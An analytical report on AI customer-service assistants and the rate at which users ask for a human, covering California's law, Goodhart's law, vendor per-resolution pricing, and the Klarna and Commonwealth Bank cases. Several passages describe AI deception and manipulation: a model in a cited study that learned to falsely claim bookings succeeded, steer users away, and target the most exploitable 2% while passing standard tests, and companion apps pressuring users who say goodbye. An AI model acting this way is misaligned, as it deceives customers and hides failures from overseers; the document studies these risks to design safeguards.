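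The Reason Foundation (2026), in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots*, called an earlier version of the bill too rigid because it required a connection to a human within five minutes. The objection was fair, since even Dukes and Zhu, who are critical of call centres, accept that complaints arrive unpredictably and some queues are unavoidable. The enacted law allows 15 minutes or an appointment, and makes an exception for unforeseen problems.

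InternetWorks, an industry group that the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, complained that the bill treated free apps, paid subscriptions and business tools alike. The enacted text excludes services with a free version and lines that serve only other businesses. These changes address much of the criticism but leave more users without a guaranteed way to reach a person.

### Comparing service before and after the law

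The law creates a natural comparison because it protects customers in California and not those elsewhere. A national company could use difference-in-differences, as the telecoms study of voice-based AI did, with the other states as the comparison. Suppose the rate rises from 7.5% to 13.5% in California and from 7.5% to 8.5% elsewhere:

*(13.5 − 7.5) − (8.5 − 7.5) = 5 percentage points*

If the assistant is the same in every state, the extra five points probably come from people who wanted a human before but couldn't find one or had given up trying.

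The comparison fails if the company changes its service nationwide, which may be simpler than running two versions. The rates would rise together, and the calculation would show no effect even if the change had helped many people. Companies may also have started to comply early, so the "before" figures should come from the months before the governor signed the bill. Comparing companies just above the $500 million threshold with similar ones just below it would also help, though few may be close enough to it.

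Even a clean result would combine the effects of several changes, since the law covers how customers ask for a human, how long they wait and the disclosure that a chatbot isn't human. Any of these could increase requests. To separate them, a company would need to randomise one at a time, for example by giving some customers a more prominent button while everyone gets the same maximum wait.

Researchers without access to a company's logs may struggle to make the comparison. An early version of the bill required companies to have a process for complaints from people who couldn't reach staff, but the enacted text doesn't. Nor does it require companies to report how many people ask for a human or how long they wait. Researchers would have to use test callers, some with account addresses in California and some elsewhere, and make the first round of calls before 1 January.

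## What happens when the rate becomes a target

Suppose the shop offers the manager of its assistant a bonus for cutting the request rate from 15% to 12%. Until then, the shop had used the rate only to see how things were going, but now the manager has a reason to lower it whether or not that helps customers.

According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people try to use them to control something. Today people usually state Goodhart's law more simply, saying that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target. The researchers Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen, and all four can affect the request rate.

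*Regressional* failure happens because a measure and a goal are never perfectly correlated. If the shop tries 20 versions of its assistant and keeps the one with the lowest request rate, that version's low rate will be partly due to luck. If real differences between the versions are about as large as chance differences, about half of the winner's lead over the average will disappear the following month.

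*Extremal* failure happens when a relationship stops holding outside its usual range. Among assistants with request rates between 10% and 20%, the one with the lower rate may usually be better. A rate of 0.5% more likely means that users can't work out how to ask for a human.

*Causal* failure comes from acting on the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. The assistant's failures cause requests, so hiding the button reduces requests but not failures. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises *adversarial* failure as someone deliberately gaming the measure. The manager with the bonus or a company that sells assistants might do this.

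El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure differs greatly from the goal. Most changes to the shop's assistant probably lower requests a little and help customers a little. A few, such as falsely telling users that no staff are available, lower requests a lot and leave customers worse off. The harder someone searches for the lowest rate, the more likely they are to choose one of those few.

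### Two ways to reach 12%

The equation for the request rate, *R = F·a + (1 − F)·b*, shows the manager's options. She can lower *F*, the share of conversations in which the assistant fails, or *a*, the chance that a failed user asks for a human:

*fewer failures: 0.193 × 0.354 + 0.807 × 0.064 = 12%*

*failed users ask less: 0.297 × 0.253 + 0.703 × 0.064 = 12%*

| | Before | Fewer failures | Failed users ask less |
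|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant failures | 2,970 | 1,930 | 2,970 |
| Requests for a human | 1,500 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Transfers | 1,700 | 1,460 | 1,460 |
| Containment rate | 83% | 85.4% | 85.4% |

The table assumes that the shop still grants 80% of requests and makes 500 transfers that nobody asked for. The last three rows don't show which option the manager chose.

Preventing failures can cost far more than lowering *a*. Suppose that preventing 1,040 failures a month means connecting the assistant to the shop's refund and courier systems, which costs $90,000. Each transfer costs $6 in staff time, so 240 fewer transfers save $1,440 a month, and these savings alone would take more than five years to cover the cost. To lower *a*, the manager can add one line telling the assistant to always suggest another solution before mentioning staff. This saves the same $1,440 a month from the start, but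 300 customers a month stop asking for help they need. If staff would have reached 240 of them and solved 80% of their problems, 192 customers a month lose a solution.

The manager may honestly believe that one more suggestion helps people, see the rate of requests for a human fall, and take that as proof that the suggestion helps.

She could also lower *b*, the chance that a user asks for a human when the assistant hasn't failed, by telling customers with late returns that staff follow the same rules. This is harmless if staff do follow them.

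The same choice arises in training. Suppose a developer scores an assistant −1 for each conversation in which the user asks for a human and 0 for every other. If the assistant finds a customer's parcel, the conversation scores 0, but it also scores 0 if the assistant convinces her that nobody can help. An assistant that can't trace parcels or issue refunds can learn from this score only how to discourage people from asking for a human.

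### What vendors charge for

Some companies that sell assistants now charge for each problem solved, so their revenue depends on how they define "solved". Intercom charges $0.99 per "outcome" for its assistant, Fin. One kind of outcome is a resolution, which Intercom counts when a customer confirms that the answer was satisfactory or leaves after an answer without asking for more help. If the customer doesn't reply within 24 hours of an answer, Intercom counts an "assumed resolution". Intercom states in its FAQ that it charges for a customer who leaves because they are frustrated with Fin's answer.

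Intercom doesn't charge if the customer asks for a person, comes back to the same conversation for more help, or goes silent after Fin asks a question. For phone calls, it also waives the fee when a caller hangs up during a transfer.

Under these rules, the shop could pay for its 4,800 confirmed resolutions and for up to 3,200 silent departures:

*8,000 × $0.99 = $7,920*

The shop's checks found 1,280 failures among the silent departures and 240 among the confirmed resolutions. Up to $1,505 of the bill, or 19%, would therefore be for problems the assistant didn't solve.

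Hiding the human option raises the bill for a shop that pays per resolution. In the earlier example, 750 customers left silently instead of asking for a person, which could add up to $742.50 a month to what the shop pays Intercom. The shop would willingly pay this, since 600 fewer transfers save it $3,600. Paying per resolution gives buyers some reason to check that the resolutions are real, but not when a false resolution costs less than a transfer.

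By default, Fin hands over customers who ask for a person or show frustration, and Intercom advises operators to add rules that make a handover more likely. But the assumed resolution still produces odd charges. In *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, a 2025 thread on Intercom's customer forum, bosbeest complained that Intercom had charged for a resolution even though staff had spotted a wrong answer and corrected it before the customer could click "Talk to Human". Intercom's current rules still allow this charge, because the customer had received an answer and hadn't asked for help.

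Zendesk used to count a conversation as resolved after 72 hours of silence if an AI check found the assistant's answer relevant and certain other conditions held. But a relevant answer may not help, as when a customer with a missing parcel gets a tracking link they have already seen. In May 2026 the company divided resolutions into "contained" and "verified" (Zendesk, *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting*, 2026). The assistant handles a contained resolution without a person or any follow-up, and a verified one also has signals that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. Zendesk charges only for verified resolutions, which is an improvement, but its announcement doesn't list the signals, so some conversations that customers left without replying may still count as verified.

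Zendesk's headline figure, the automated resolution rate, used to include only verified resolutions and now includes contained ones too. If Zendesk verified exactly the shop's 4,800 resolutions and counted every customer who left silently as contained, the reported rate would jump from 48% to 80% without any change in service. Zendesk recalculates up to two years of past figures, so the dashboard chart would not show the jump. A manager whose target came from an old printed report would find it easier to meet.

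Zendesk (2026) says the AI check on each resolution it charges for is independent, but TechRadar notes that the checking model is Zendesk's own. A separate model is less likely to repeat the assistant's mistakes, but Zendesk still earns more when the model approves more resolutions.

Sierra, another vendor, agrees with each client on what counts as an outcome. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* promises that unresolved and escalated cases are free "in most cases" and doesn't mention customers who leave silently. AWS, which lists Sierra's product in its online marketplace, says the terms are private, so outsiders can't check them. Sierra's *Outcomemaxxing* (2026) concedes that this kind of pricing works only when a result clearly comes from the software, which is hard to show when a customer leaves silently.

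Sierra lists a "saved cancellation" among its examples of a valuable outcome, meaning a customer who was going to cancel and didn't. Everyone gains if the assistant fixed the problem that made her want to leave. But the client could owe Sierra the same fee if the assistant offered her three discounts and never mentioned the cancellation form, and Sierra would then be earning money from misalignment with users.

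### Klarna

Two well-known reversals show how companies can misjudge an assistant by watching the wrong figures. In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, published results for an assistant built on OpenAI's technology, in an announcement reproduced in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*. In its first month the assistant had 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Satisfaction was on a par with human agents, repeat enquiries fell by 25%, and customers resolved their problems in less than 2 minutes instead of 11.

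The fall in repeat enquiries is the best of these figures because it depends on what customers did afterwards, though repeat enquiries would also fall if more customers gave up. The satisfaction comparison is weaker because staff still handled a third of the chats, and if those were the harder ones, customers would have been less satisfied whoever answered. None of the figures shows how many people asked for a human.

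The claim about 700 agents implies that either many of the chats were very easy or Klarna assumed that staff handle several at once. At 160 working hours a month, 700 people would have less than three minutes for each of the 2.3 million chats.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had played too large a part in how the company organised customer service, and that this had resulted in "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to speak to a person, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). He gave no figures, so we can't tell whether the results from 2024 had got worse or had never measured the quality he meant.

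The reversal was smaller than it sounded. The new scheme began with two agents, and Klarna meant them to eventually replace outsourced workers, not the assistant. March (2025) reports in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that Siemiatkowski was clarifying his comments within two weeks.

By February 2026 he was saying that a growing share of Klarna's staff would be supporting customers (Mukherjee, 2026, *Sweden's Klarna surpasses $1 billion in fourth-quarter revenue*). That month Klarna reported that its headcount had fallen by 49% since late 2022 and credited AI with much of its efficiency. The headcount probably excludes outsourced agents, who numbered a few thousand in 2025, so it doesn't show how many people were answering customers. Klarna seems to have kept the assistant and decided that a human option is worth paying for. Figures on requests and waiting times would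 be needed to tell whether customers now reach a person more easily.

### Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot on its enquiries line. It had told the Finance Sector Union that its AI agents were reducing calls to staff, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank expected the bot to remove 2,000 calls a week, The Market Online reports.

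Even if the bot had done so, the figure looks too small to justify the cuts. Spread over 45 people and a five-day week, 2,000 calls come to about nine per person per day. Unless the calls were very long, staff would have had plenty of other work.

Calls rose instead. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* describes managers offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union had an obvious interest in saying so, but after it took the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, the bank conceded that workloads had increased. That August the bank apologised and let the workers choose whether to stay. According to techpartner.news' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, a spokesperson admitted that the bank's assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

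The reason calls rose is unclear. Some customers may have given up on the bot and phoned again. A count of calls that ended with the bot would then have recorded each failure as a saving. Or demand may have risen for another reason, and the bot may have kept it from rising further. The bank could have found out by sending randomly chosen callers straight to staff for a few weeks and comparing how often they called back with how often the other callers did.

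The bank kept using AI in customer service after its apology. In 2026 it decided to expand its use of an AI agent beyond its retail business, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. The agent connects customers to suitable support. The bank also cut more jobs, this time among technology staff, as Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports. In November 2026 a parliamentary inquiry questioned the heads of Australia's four largest banks for two days about thousands of job cuts linked to AI and offshoring, according to AAP's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

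Neither company has said it set a target for requests for a human. Klarna's chief executive blamed a focus on cost, and Commonwealth Bank relied on call volume. Cost, call volume and the request rate all improve when a customer gives up.

### Training a model on what users do

Training can produce shortcuts that no manager would think of. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. They had it talk to users played by other language models, which gave it positive or negative feedback. They then trained the model on this feedback and repeated the process.

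In one of their settings, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through, to carry on as if it hadn't yet tried, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. To prevent this, the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lies about bookings stopped, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

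In a therapy-like setting, only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise those users from the information it had about them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

Two years earlier, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) had treated adversarial gaming as a future problem because the models it studied weren't capable enough for it. The model that Williams and colleagues trained needed no initial strategy, because its replies varied at random and training reinforced the ones users rewarded.

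These results apply fairly directly to the shop's refunds. A customer who believes that her refund has gone through has no reason to ask for a human that day, so rewarding the assistant for fewer requests would favour falsely telling her that it had. In one respect the request rate is an even worse reward than a thumbs-up. A fair-minded user might give a thumbs-up to an assistant that admits its refund tool has failed, but she would still ask for a person afterwards, so training on the request rate would penalise the assistant for telling her the truth.

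The experiment is weaker evidence of how often this would happen in practice. The users were simulated, conversations lasted one or two turns, and the model was very small by 2026 standards. But larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour, and the researchers expected better training methods to make manipulation more effective. A customer who never gets her refund will come back, so a reward that covered the following weeks would penalise the lie, but it wouldn't penalise talking her out of the claim.

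### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Some deployed systems already pressure users who want to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six apps that offer AI friends or partners. They had a language model chat with each app 200 times, ended each chat with one of a set of prepared goodbyes, and recorded the reply. In the five apps with a commercial focus on engagement, 37.4% of replies used emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used none, which brought the share across all 1,200 goodbyes to 31%.

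This doesn't show that the companies trained their apps to behave this way, because a character that a user designed to be clingy might produce the same replies. Flourish shows that an app can work without such replies.

The researchers then had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could leave at once or stay for up to 10 more minutes.

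| The companion's reply to the goodbye | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Says a polite goodbye | 16 | 0.23 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.60 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 |
| Begs the user to stay | 42 | 0.93 |

People who stayed longer weren't enjoying themselves more. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" tactic, and anger explained some of the extra messages in every group. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app. An operator that counted only time spent would have seen an improvement in every group.

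A request for a human is also an attempt to leave the assistant, so a reply such as "before I transfer you, there's one more thing I can try" could work in much the same way. The closest parallel in customer service is a cancellation, where the operator earns money if the customer stays. Refunds differ because the shop saves more if the customer gives up than if she keeps chatting. She also has money at stake, which may make her harder to delay than someone chatting with a stranger's chatbot for $3. The experiment is therefore good evidence that pressure at the moment of leaving changes behaviour without making people happier, but we can't infer from it how many requests for a human such pressure would prevent.

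The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion apps in September 2025. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites both the inquiry and the study of goodbyes. Researchers have given less attention to service assistants that stall people who ask for a human, although an experiment on them would be easy to run.

### When transfers pay

An operator worried about this might instead reward its assistant for transferring people. But an assistant that earns a point for every transfer scores best by transferring everyone, including the customer whose delivery address it could have changed in seconds. Even without that incentive, models in *PersonaChatBench* passed many customers to a manager after already approving their claims.

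Extra transfers can slow down service much faster than they add work. Suppose the shop has one member of staff on duty at a time, who could handle 3,400 transfers a month at 4 minutes each. With 1,700 transfers, she is busy half the time. In a simple model of a queue, where customers arrive at random and some problems take much longer than others, the average wait depends on *u*, the share of time she is busy:

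*average wait = 4 minutes × u ÷ (1 − u)*

*u = 0.5: 4 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 4 minutes*

*u = 0.9: 4 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 36 minutes*

If the assistant transferred another 1,360 customers, her workload would rise by 80% and the average wait would be nine times as long. Many of those waiting would be people the assistant had failed. Some would give up, and others would learn not to ask next time. A reward meant to protect access to a human would then lower *a*, just as hiding the button does.

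Intercom's pricing contains a mild version of this incentive. It charges the same $0.99 when Fin completes a "Procedure handoff", a series of steps that the operator has set up to end with a transfer. Intercom explains that some operators need a human involved for compliance. The charge makes sense in a case like the burning heater, because the vendor doesn't lose money when its assistant transfers someone who needs a person. But Intercom also earns as much from a planned transfer as from solving a difficult problem. The operator pays both the fee and the staff, so it has a reason to keep such procedures rare.

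The shop could avoid both extremes by scoring outcomes instead of transfers, with one penalty for a failure and another for a needless transfer. But it would need to know which conversations failed, and it can't learn that from the request rate.

### Safeguards and their limits

The easiest protection is to publish the request rate alongside measures that respond differently to cheating than to real improvement. If the manager prevents 1,040 failures, confirmed resolutions could rise from 4,800 to as many as 5,840. If she only discourages people from asking, confirmed resolutions stay at 4,800 and the audit finds more failures among silent departures.

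Each added measure can become a target too. Intercom accepts "Ok thanks" as confirmation, and many people in the companion experiment were polite to a chatbot that was pestering them. An assistant that keeps asking "Did that help?" will collect a lot of confirmations. Payment records are harder to fake but don't cover every problem. The shop could withhold the bonus if any measure gets worse, but a measure can look worse by chance. With five independent measures and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, at least one would look worse in 23% of months in which nothing had changed.

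Audits are harder to game if the auditors draw their own random sample and earn the same whatever they find. That rules out the manager, the vendor, and a vendor's evaluation model working alone. Outside auditors still depend on the operator's logs, and if the operator chooses them, they may want to be hired again. A random sample can also miss harm to a small group. If an assistant misled only the most trusting 2% of users, a sample of 400 conversations would include about eight of their conversations. Williams and colleagues found that AI judges often failed to recognise subtle steering, so human reviewers could easily overlook some of the eight. Auditors should therefore take larger samples from groups whose requests for a human have fallen sharply.

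The shop can also keep requests for a human out of the assistant's training and use them only to check its performance. This removes the direct reward for discouraging people, but training on containment would bring much of it back, and training on customer ratings might too. Choosing between versions by their request rates is also a weak form of training. The shop would also lose a useful training signal, since requests show where the assistant is failing. A reasonable compromise is for people to read the requests and fix the broken tools or missing permissions behind them, without rewarding the model for a lower count.

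A fixed human option limits how far anyone can push *a* down. The button keeps the same place, wording and maximum wait, and neither the manager nor the vendor can change them. Software outside the language model should carry out the transfer, so that the model can't make another suggestion first. At $6 per transfer, granting the 300 requests that the shop now leaves unmet would cost $1,800 a month. A manager who can't move the button could still cut the staff behind it, so the shop also has to budget for enough staff to meet the maximum wait. The button doesn't help a customer whom the assistant has wrongly told that her refund is on its way, because she has no reason to press it.
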